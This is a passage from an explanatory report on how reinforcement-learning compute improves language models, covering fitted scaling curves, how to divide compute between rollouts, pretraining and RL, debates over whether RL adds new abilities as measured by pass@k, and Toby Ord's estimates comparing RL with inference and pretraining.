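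On harder problems, the same model's odds might start at 1 to 1,000 and also rise tenfold each time. Its pass rate would then go from 0.1 percent to 1, 9 and 50 percent, and the curve would appear to be accelerating. Because the two tests give opposite impressions of the same training run, a flat curve on one test doesn't show that the model's ability has stopped growing.

The ceiling of 0.65 is well below 1, partly because as training on a fixed problem set continues, the model solves more of the problems either every time or never, and these no longer produce a learning signal. Some problems may also need more reasoning than the token limit allows. *A* is therefore the limit for a particular model, problem set and recipe. The larger model and the longer rollouts both raised it.

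The training data can matter as much. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) draws on 849 models trained to use simulated apps. A formula with one fixed ceiling missed the scores of the largest runs by 0.17 on average. Letting the ceiling vary with the composition of the training data reduced the error to 0.03. The fitted ceiling was higher when the training data covered more apps and included more complex user data.

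*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to the share of theorems a model has proved. The estimated ceiling changes by only 1.1 percent when half the data points are left out at random. The paper still treats the fit as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can run a model forever to observe the true ceiling. If the curve has the right shape, a stable fit means that the data points give a consistent estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the shape is right.

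### Fits without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that a power law with no ceiling fitted their runs very well. They trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure is the failure rate *L*, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

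$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N) \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *E* sets the height of the line. The efficiency *k* determines how much the model gains from extra compute. If *k* is 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.79. *k* rises with model size but approaches a maximum, *K*max, and grows little beyond 32 billion parameters. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one, because the same compute allows more updates on a smaller model.

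With constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula correctly predicted how efficiently the 72-billion one would learn. The same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the formula implies that enough compute would bring the failure rate to zero. The power law was wrong in the same way on Khatri and colleagues' run, where it predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

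The two results are compatible if Tan and colleagues stopped before their models began to level off. Their runs end at around 10²⁰ FLOPs. Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model of only 8 billion parameters for 7,400 updates of 2,048 rollouts each. If we assume the rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, that run used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 80 times as much compute.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether repeating problems does harm. With the total number of training examples fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when every problem was new. At 100 repetitions it began to overfit. So about ten passes over the data probably didn't distort the 16,000-hour runs much. The gains stayed mostly within mathematics, with little improvement in coding or science, and the larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

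Some developers report a third pattern, log-linear growth, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes this pattern for a commercial model on its training problems, both in the pass rate and in the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Meta measures compute only in training steps, so outsiders can't compare the curve with others.

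In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the log-linear curve with the sigmoid on the same runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 updates, fitted both curves, then continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

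Both curves can fit because a short stretch of a sigmoid is nearly straight. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which RL makes some reasoning strategies more likely than others. In that model, both curves approximate progress with an error that grows no faster than the square of the range they cover. A developer who has increased compute only two- or threefold therefore usually can't tell from how well each curve fits whether a ceiling is near.

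### Dividing the compute within a run

The curves so far treat RL compute as a single quantity, but a developer also has to decide what to spend it on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count it in rollouts and split the total into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

The total number of rollouts is the number of problems in each update (*B*p) times the number of rollouts per problem (*n*) times the number of updates (*M*). With 32 problems per update, 1,024,000 rollouts allow 4,000 updates at 8 rollouts per problem or 250 updates at 128. More rollouts per problem give a more accurate estimate of which attempts were better than usual, but the model is updated less often.

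The comparisons took about 120,000 GPU-hours and used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With little compute, few rollouts per problem worked best. The best number rose with compute until it leveled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, it leveled off at about 512, and using 2,048 rollouts brought no improvement over that. On the same problems, varying the number of problems per update changed the final score by about 2 percent, compared with 9 percent for varying the number of rollouts.

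The best number of rollouts per problem leveled off earlier on hard problems than on easier ones, even though the model solved the hard ones at most about 6 percent of the time. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that very large groups of rollouts waste compute on problems the model still never solves, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where it has begun to succeed. The best number also depends on the goal. More rollouts per problem helped the model solve a wider range of the hard problems at least once in four attempts, but on the easier set they mainly helped it succeed on all four.

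In a tabular setting, where what a model learns about one problem doesn't affect the others, theory favors more updates over more rollouts. The experiments favored more rollouts, which Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute to interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Some problems in the easier set ended training with a pass rate near zero, and using more rollouts per problem spread progress more evenly. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem had hardly any effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems per batch.

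Scoring the rollouts can take compute too. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides a fixed budget between generating rollouts, updating the model and running a reward model. When a simple program scored the answers, the run with the highest training reward spent about 72 percent of its compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps, the best run spent about 44 percent on updates, partly because the reward model used some of the budget. A larger policy (the model in training) also leaves less compute for everything else, since each token takes more.

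The best split also depended on how Wilhelm and Kao judged the result. Final answers were usually most accurate after many updates, but a model's ratings of the reasoning were highest at a middle setting. The experiments were small. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and each problem got just two rollouts. The best accuracies for the five kinds of reward ranged from 0.698 to 0.714 on 500 test questions, and chance could easily explain that spread. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim a general rule, but their results support the narrower claim that two runs with equal FLOPs may have quite different effects on a model.

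### Predicting progress in games

Researchers had trouble with uneven scores before they applied RL to language models. Performance in a game is usually measured by the return, the total reward in one episode, which can barely move for a long time and then jump when the program discovers a new source of points. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaced the return with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute that could produce an equally good player. On this measure, progress followed power laws. But because the measure is itself an amount of compute, it can't be used to predict what score more compute will achieve.

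*Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget. Longer tasks changed the coefficient of this relationship but not the exponent, so the best size shifts by the same factor at every budget. This is encouraging for extrapolating from short tasks to long ones, but it concerns the choice of model size, not how quickly performance improves.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a different measure, the Elo ratings known from chess, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study from October. They trained small networks to play Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, and tested each network on the same 1,024 instances of its game. For every pair of networks, the one with the higher return on an instance won it. They calculated the ratings from these wins.

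Unlike a pass rate, an Elo rating has no ceiling, because it measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means a player beats one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80 percent of the time. The same kind of line fitted to raw return predicted larger runs poorly in Starpilot and didn't fit even the smaller runs in Craftax.

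Zheng and colleagues fitted the Elo lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, then tested whether the lines held for runs of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

| Training compute | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, actual | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 points, as in the bottom row, means that the predicted player would beat the actual one 61 percent of the time, which is fairly accurate for a hundredfold extrapolation. But both of the largest runs fell short of the prediction, and the last tenfold increase in Craftax added only 98 points, less than half of what the line predicts. The researchers tried only one configuration per game at that budget, so a better one might have come closer, or the gains from compute may be starting to slow. The Craftax player still scored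 54.0 percent on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6 percent, though it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier player on 4 billion.

Smooth overall progress also hid changes in which network size did better. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the game. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy, and later to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. Reaching the first dungeon doesn't require fighting, so they give up the first skill while learning the second. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require extra capacity, so the smaller network does better at this stage because it gets more practice for the same compute.

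Such reversals depend on how a particular game assigns rewards, so Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws to hold for arbitrary RL environments. They tested a single algorithm, and they think another might scale differently even in the same game.

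## How much does the result depend on pretraining?

RL can only reinforce what a model produces. If the base model almost never solves a problem, there are almost no successes to reward, and more updates on that problem achieve little. How much RL compute helps therefore depends on how likely the pretrained model is to produce correct answers.

### Solutions the model almost never tries

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in each rollout, it needs 1/*p* rollouts on average to succeed once, so a solution with a probability of one in a million takes about a million rollouts to appear. With 16 rollouts per group, about one group in 62,500 would contain it, and in all the others every advantage would be zero. DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so it would have had about five successes to learn from if every problem had been this hard.

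Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive a similar result for a single token (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards). The model computes each token's probability from a score, *z*, and one update changes that score on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v) - \sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big]$$

Here π(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, *A*(*v*) is its advantage, and η is the size of the training step. If the advantages average to zero, the formula reduces to η π(*v*) *A*(*v*). The score of a token with probability 0.001 then moves 1/500 as far as that of a token with probability 0.5 and the same advantage.

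Coverage is the term for how much probability a model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model, π̂, with a reference source of answers, π:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the reference's answers that the model gives at least *N* times less often than the reference does, so a lower share means better coverage. If the reference is an ideal solver that gives a certain proof half the time, and the model gives it once in two million attempts, the model gives it a million times less often. The proof then counts as missing when *N* is 1,000 but not when *N* is 10 million.

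Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well a model does when it draws *N* answers and a checker keeps the best one. They don't prove this for RL, but they write that some form of coverage is probably necessary there too.

Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to coverage because the loss is an average, while coverage depends on the answers whose probability the model underestimates most. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as a measure closely related to the loss kept improving.

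### A joint law from chess

Training many language models with different amounts of pretraining and RL would be very expensive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied both in small models that play chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

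The main analysis covers 36 runs, with four model sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the pass rate *R* followed

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}\right) \qquad f(L) \approx 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*RL the RL compute in FLOPs. The first term, *f*, is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. Cutting the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises *f* from 14 to 24 percent. The second term gives the effect of using more or less RL compute than that, where *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase. *g* rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. Ten times as many tokens added 0.016 to 0.019 to *g*, depending on which model size Shen and colleagues left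 out of the fit.

More pretraining thus raised both the pass rate at a given amount of RL and the speed of further improvement. It probably also raised the ceiling on the pass rate, but only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

When some runs were left out of the fit, the law predicted their results with a typical error of about 0.02. When Shen and colleagues left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error on those runs was 0.048. They found the same pattern in a language model with about a billion parameters. They saved the model at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with more pretraining ended up better at mathematics and improved faster.

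### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to take compute from pretraining to do more RL. At the best split, moving a little compute either way gains nothing. If we ignore the small cost of fine-tuning, this happens when

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{\text{gain per tenfold increase in RL compute}}{\text{gain per tenfold increase in pretraining compute}}$$

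with both gains measured at their current rates. Suppose ten times the RL would add 4 points to the pass rate and ten times the pretraining would add 16. RL should then get a quarter as much compute as pretraining, or 20 percent of the total. If, at a larger budget, the gain from pretraining has dropped to 10 points, the RL share should rise to 29 percent.

Shen and colleagues' estimates showed a similar trend. They calculated that the best RL share is about 20 percent at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28 percent where a 680-million-parameter model does. In their actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5 to 32 percent. A range of splits around the estimated optimum would do almost as well, so the upward trend is more informative than any one percentage.

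RL's share of compute rises with the budget because pretraining loss approaches a floor, estimated at 0.41 for chess, so each further tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less. Within the measured range, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance by about the same amount, and the improvement is larger for models with more pretraining. With a small budget, switching to RL early leaves the model too weak to earn much reward.

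These splits are optimized for a single attempt. Pass@*k* instead measures the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest of the four models, but for the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, while more pretraining could still improve it. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them all should therefore put a larger share of compute into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

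### Why the law can't set a frontier budget

The law is a straight line that approximates part of the sigmoid curve Khatri and colleagues fitted, but unlike the sigmoid, it has no ceiling. For a chess model at the loss floor, the law predicts a pass rate of 0.68 after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 0.06, the predicted pass rate at 10²⁶ FLOPs would be 1.04, above the maximum possible rate of 1. The line already failed on easier puzzles, where the larger models solved nearly all of them and gained little from more RL.

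Shen and colleagues considered total budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOPs, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. The best split also depends on how quickly the returns to pretraining shrink, which differs between chess and language. In the standard formula for pretraining loss, the data term falls as a power of the number of tokens, with an exponent of about 0.68 for chess and 0.28 for language. The figure of 28 percent for chess is therefore little help in choosing the split for a large language model, though the reason for the rising share could apply there too.

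Evidence from a larger model supports the link between loss and RL results, but not any particular split between pretraining and RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment on a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Cursor gave the model three different amounts of extra pretraining, mostly on code, followed by the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own codebase earned more reward after a fixed number of RL steps. Because the experiment compared only three versions at one stopping point, it can't show whether the extra pretraining raised the highest reward RL could reach or only sped up learning. Cursor also measured loss on text much like the tasks, which is more likely to predict performance than loss on general text.

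### New abilities or better reliability?

The flat pass@16 in chess fits a pattern that researchers have argued over since 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, their base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

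In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL updates | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and RL raises one rate to 90 percent and lowers the other to 0.1 percent. The average pass rate rises from 2 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from 99 to 61 percent.

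Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding some solutions it could already produce, but worse at finding others. On the 2024 AIME, one RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@*k* curve.

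Repeated training on the same problems may have contributed to the narrowing. At 128 problems per update, the 450 updates amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 problems. Cursor, by contrast, never trains on the same prompt twice, and it reports that both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose throughout Composer 2's RL run.

In its ProRL paper (2025), NVIDIA argued that earlier runs had been too short and concentrated on subjects the base models already knew well. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and ran GRPO for an unusually long time on a wider range of tasks. To keep the model's answers from becoming too similar, NVIDIA penalized drift from a reference copy of the model that it regularly updated, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. NVIDIA reported that the trained model solved tasks that the starting model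 failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three NVIDIA-affiliated researchers, retested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks. ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model on a few kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph coloring, where the model must color a network so that no two connected points match. On another version, ProRL solved 96 percent of problems at the first attempt and the starting model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

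Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits NVIDIA's argument that RL adds more in less familiar subjects. But 113 of the 175 losses were also outside mathematics.

Yao and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right about different stages of training. Suppose a model often uses a method that works 60 percent of the time and rarely uses one that works 90 percent of the time. Early training mostly reinforces the common method, which can make the rare one even rarer. Once the common method dominates, its average advantage is close to zero while the rare method's is positive, so training favors the rare method when the model tries it. This could explain why long runs find new solutions, but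 Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two benchmarks, where the number of problems the model could solve rose partway through training and then fell below its starting level.

### How pass@k can mislead

A high pass@*k* can overstate what a base model can do, because with enough attempts the model will guess some answers correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to 64 percent of problems within 1,024 attempts, and to nearly all of them within 8,192. This weakens one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, in which the starting model solved 93.3 percent of the 2024 AIME within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3 percent.

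Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. Setting aside one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems. They also found the same crossover in coding, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

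Pass@*k* can also make it look as if RL taught a model to solve problems that it could already solve on rare occasions. If a model fails in all *n* attempts, we can be 95 percent confident only that its probability of success is below about 3/*n*. That limit is almost 5 percent for 64 attempts and about 0.02 percent for 16,384. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so a problem that RL appears to make solvable may have gone from one success in 50,000 attempts to one in ten. That is reasonably called a new ability if we care about success on a single attempt, but not if we care about whether the model could produce the solution at all before RL.

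The same limit applies to problems that drop out of the solved set. Such a problem may have gone from one success in 500 attempts to one in 5,000, which hardly matters to a user who makes one attempt. The drop matters more for later training, because the model has fewer successes to learn from.

### Tests from 2026

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model that searches a small collection of texts for information. They trained it on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original model solved 77. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. On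 mathematics, which the training didn't cover, each model solved 84 questions, including three that the other missed.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened what the agent could do. The result is suggestive because the gap between the RL-trained and original models grew with the number of attempts instead of closing. But there were only five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. They also attribute the improvement to shifting probability among strategies the original model already used, and neither model benefited from more than about two searches.

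In the chess models, Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95 percent of its probability on a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability out, and RL then gradually made the correct move the most likely. Such gains and losses can nearly cancel out in pass@16.

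If coverage is the obstacle, a few examples of the missing solutions should help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted every problem 256 times to identify those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, the model being trained learned to imitate them, and ordinary GRPO followed on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, whereas plain RL left it 0.5 points lower. Because the method combined RL with the stronger model's solutions and a choice of problems, the improvement doesn't show that RL finds such solutions by itself.

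### What this means for returns to more RL compute

Even if RL only improves reliability, it can still help a lot. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 69 percent of the test problems within 256 attempts, while the best RL-trained version solved 28 percent on the first attempt. Closing that gap would more than double the first-attempt pass rate without adding any new abilities. But as a model gets closer to reliably solving the problems its base model could solve occasionally, more RL compute will help less, and the developer will need a better base model to make much more progress.

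If RL also finds rare solutions, the compute it needs depends on how rare they are. If a model initially solves each training problem once in a million attempts, 10 million rollouts at that rate will contain about ten successes. If more pretraining or a few worked examples raise the probability to one in 10,000, the same number of rollouts will contain about a thousand. On such problems, a developer could gain more from improving coverage first than from running RL ten times as long.

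These probabilities also change during training. If learning to solve easier problems makes solutions to harder ones more likely, RL can keep producing successes to learn from, and the model can keep improving beyond what the base model could solve. On the hard chess puzzles, RL raised the probability of moves the model had almost never generated. But ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses suggest that a longer run doesn't reliably widen the range of problems a model can solve.

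## What does reinforcement learning compute buy compared with pretraining and longer reasoning?

A developer who wants better performance can pretrain a better base model, do more RL, or let the finished model generate more tokens before it answers. Generating more tokens uses inference compute, which costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas the developer pays for training only once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the three in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* and concluded that RL improves performance by far the least for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with part of his argument but questions the figures for RL and the claim that longer reasoning will stay expensive.

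### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered almost exactly a hundredfold increase, and the points on each graph lay close to a straight line.

Ord compared how quickly accuracy rose with inference compute and with RL compute. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Because accuracy rose about half as quickly with RL compute, the same gain should take about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20 to 80 percent should therefore take about 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with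 100 times more inference compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. Dividing 60 points by 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute gives 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. Using the odds of success, which aren't capped as a pass rate is, gives about 11,000. The result therefore doesn't depend much on assuming that the pass rate rises in a straight line. It depends more on reading the graph accurately, because the factor would be 1,000 if the RL line ran from 30 to 70 percent.

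Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes rest on few points. Ord had already answered part of this in November 2025, in a longer version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which includes a copy of the chart with relative compute marked on the axes. The labels confirm the hundredfold range, and the calculation needs only ratios. But the slopes still rest on the same few points, and outsiders still don't know the details of the training runs.

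A second OpenAI graph, from the launch of o3 in April 2025, is better evidence because it covers a much wider range of RL compute. It shows o1's training over three tenfold increases and o3's over one more. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the earlier slope. But both graphs come from one company and cover only one kind of mathematics problem.

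Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens show o3 matching o1 with about a third as many tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute, which at Ord's rate should improve performance as much as using about three times as many tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord notes that this would fit if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so this comparison can't confirm the rate.

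Ord argues that other companies' RL probably doesn't scale notably better than OpenAI's, because their models are about as good. But a competitor could be matching OpenAI's results with much less RL compute, and outsiders wouldn't know.

### Ord's exchange rate

To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two older estimates, from Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 Epoch AI report. By his reading, both imply that 100 times more training compute is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. If *P*, *I* and *R* are the factors by which a developer would have to multiply pretraining, inference and RL compute to get the same improvement, Ord's estimates amount to

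$$I = P^{3/2} \qquad R = I^2 \qquad R = P^3$$

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord's educated guess is that getting a similar improvement from RL alone would take 100³, or a million, times as much RL compute. He thinks this fits with his separate estimate that RL gets far less information from each FLOP than pretraining does. The link to pretraining is the weaker part of the calculation because it combines two estimates that predate o1 with slopes from a different kind of model.

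Epoch AI mainly objects to the slope for RL. It points out that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as plain GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks better methods and more varied training tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then.

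If better methods doubled OpenAI's slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute would give as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. Khatri and colleagues' results are weak evidence for a change that large. Their curves level off, so the slope depends on where in a run it is measured, and *CoScale-RL* found that their recipe didn't consistently beat GRPO on a small model. A better method may also save compute without changing the slope. It could reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, but the next tenfold increase would add no more than it would have before.

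Here is how Ord's other results change when the first figure does.

| RL increase needed to go from 20 to 80 percent | Token increase worth as much as tenfold RL | RL increase worth as much as 100 times more pretraining | Best RL share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000× | 2.5× | 32,000,000× | 21% |
| 10,000× (Ord's estimate) | 3.2× | 1,000,000× | 25% |
| 1,000× | 4.6× | 32,000× | 31% |
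| 100× | 10× | 1,000× | 40% |

The last column applies a rule from the chess experiments and isn't in Ord's essay. The rule is that compute is best split between RL and pretraining in proportion to the gain each gets from a tenfold increase. By Ord's estimate, tenfold more RL adds a third as much as tenfold more pretraining, so RL should get a third as much compute, or 25 percent of the total. This assumes that each tenfold increase keeps adding the same amount, and it ignores the compute needed to serve the model.

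The best share of training compute for RL varies only from 21 to 40 percent, although the figures in the column before it differ by a factor of 32,000. Even Ord's figure of a million implies that developers should spend a substantial part of their training compute on RL, though it counts against spending much more on RL than on pretraining.

If Ord's figure of 10,000 is ten times too high, a tenfold increase in inference compute still improves performance more than a tenfold increase in RL compute, and the same increase in pretraining compute improves it more than either. An improvement the size of a GPT generation also remains out of reach through RL alone. A developer starting with equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute would have to multiply total training compute by about 500,000 at Ord's rate, or by 16,000 at the corrected rate. If training compute grew fourfold a year, that would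 take nine and a half years or seven years, respectively. If Ord's figure is 100 times too high, the developer would need only 500 times as much compute, or four and a half years of growth, but 100 times more pretraining would achieve the same improvement with about 50 times the original total compute.

### When more RL is worth its price

Ord argues that RL was good value because it initially used such a small share of training compute that the first tenfold increases barely raised the total cost. This explanation doesn't depend on the exchange rate. In October 2025, he estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at little added cost, and in the November version he allowed for a hundredfold increase.

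How much a developer should spend on RL depends on how many people use the model. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million, RL costs $1 million, and serving the model over its lifetime costs $300 million. Making every answer three times as long would add $600 million to the serving cost. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL would give roughly the same improvement, which in this example would add $9 million.

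If RL already costs $100 million, scaling it up tenfold costs another $900 million, and longer answers become cheaper. But if the model is so popular that serving it costs $1 billion, longer answers add $2 billion, and RL is cheaper again. The break-even point is a serving cost of $450 million, or $250 million if Ord's figure of 10,000 should be 1,000. A developer with many customers may therefore have good reason to keep increasing RL after it matches pretraining, even if the returns are as poor as Ord thinks.

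### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

RL and longer reasoning are hard to separate because RL teaches models to use longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay published earlier in October 2025, Ord tried to measure how much each contributes. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had made the newer model by training the older one further.

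Ord plotted each model's test scores against the number of tokens it generated, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts lay close to a straight line, and the older model's single point was slightly below it. The vertical distance from that point to the line is the gain at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement, up to the newer model's best score, comes from generating more tokens.

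| Test | Gain at the same number of tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

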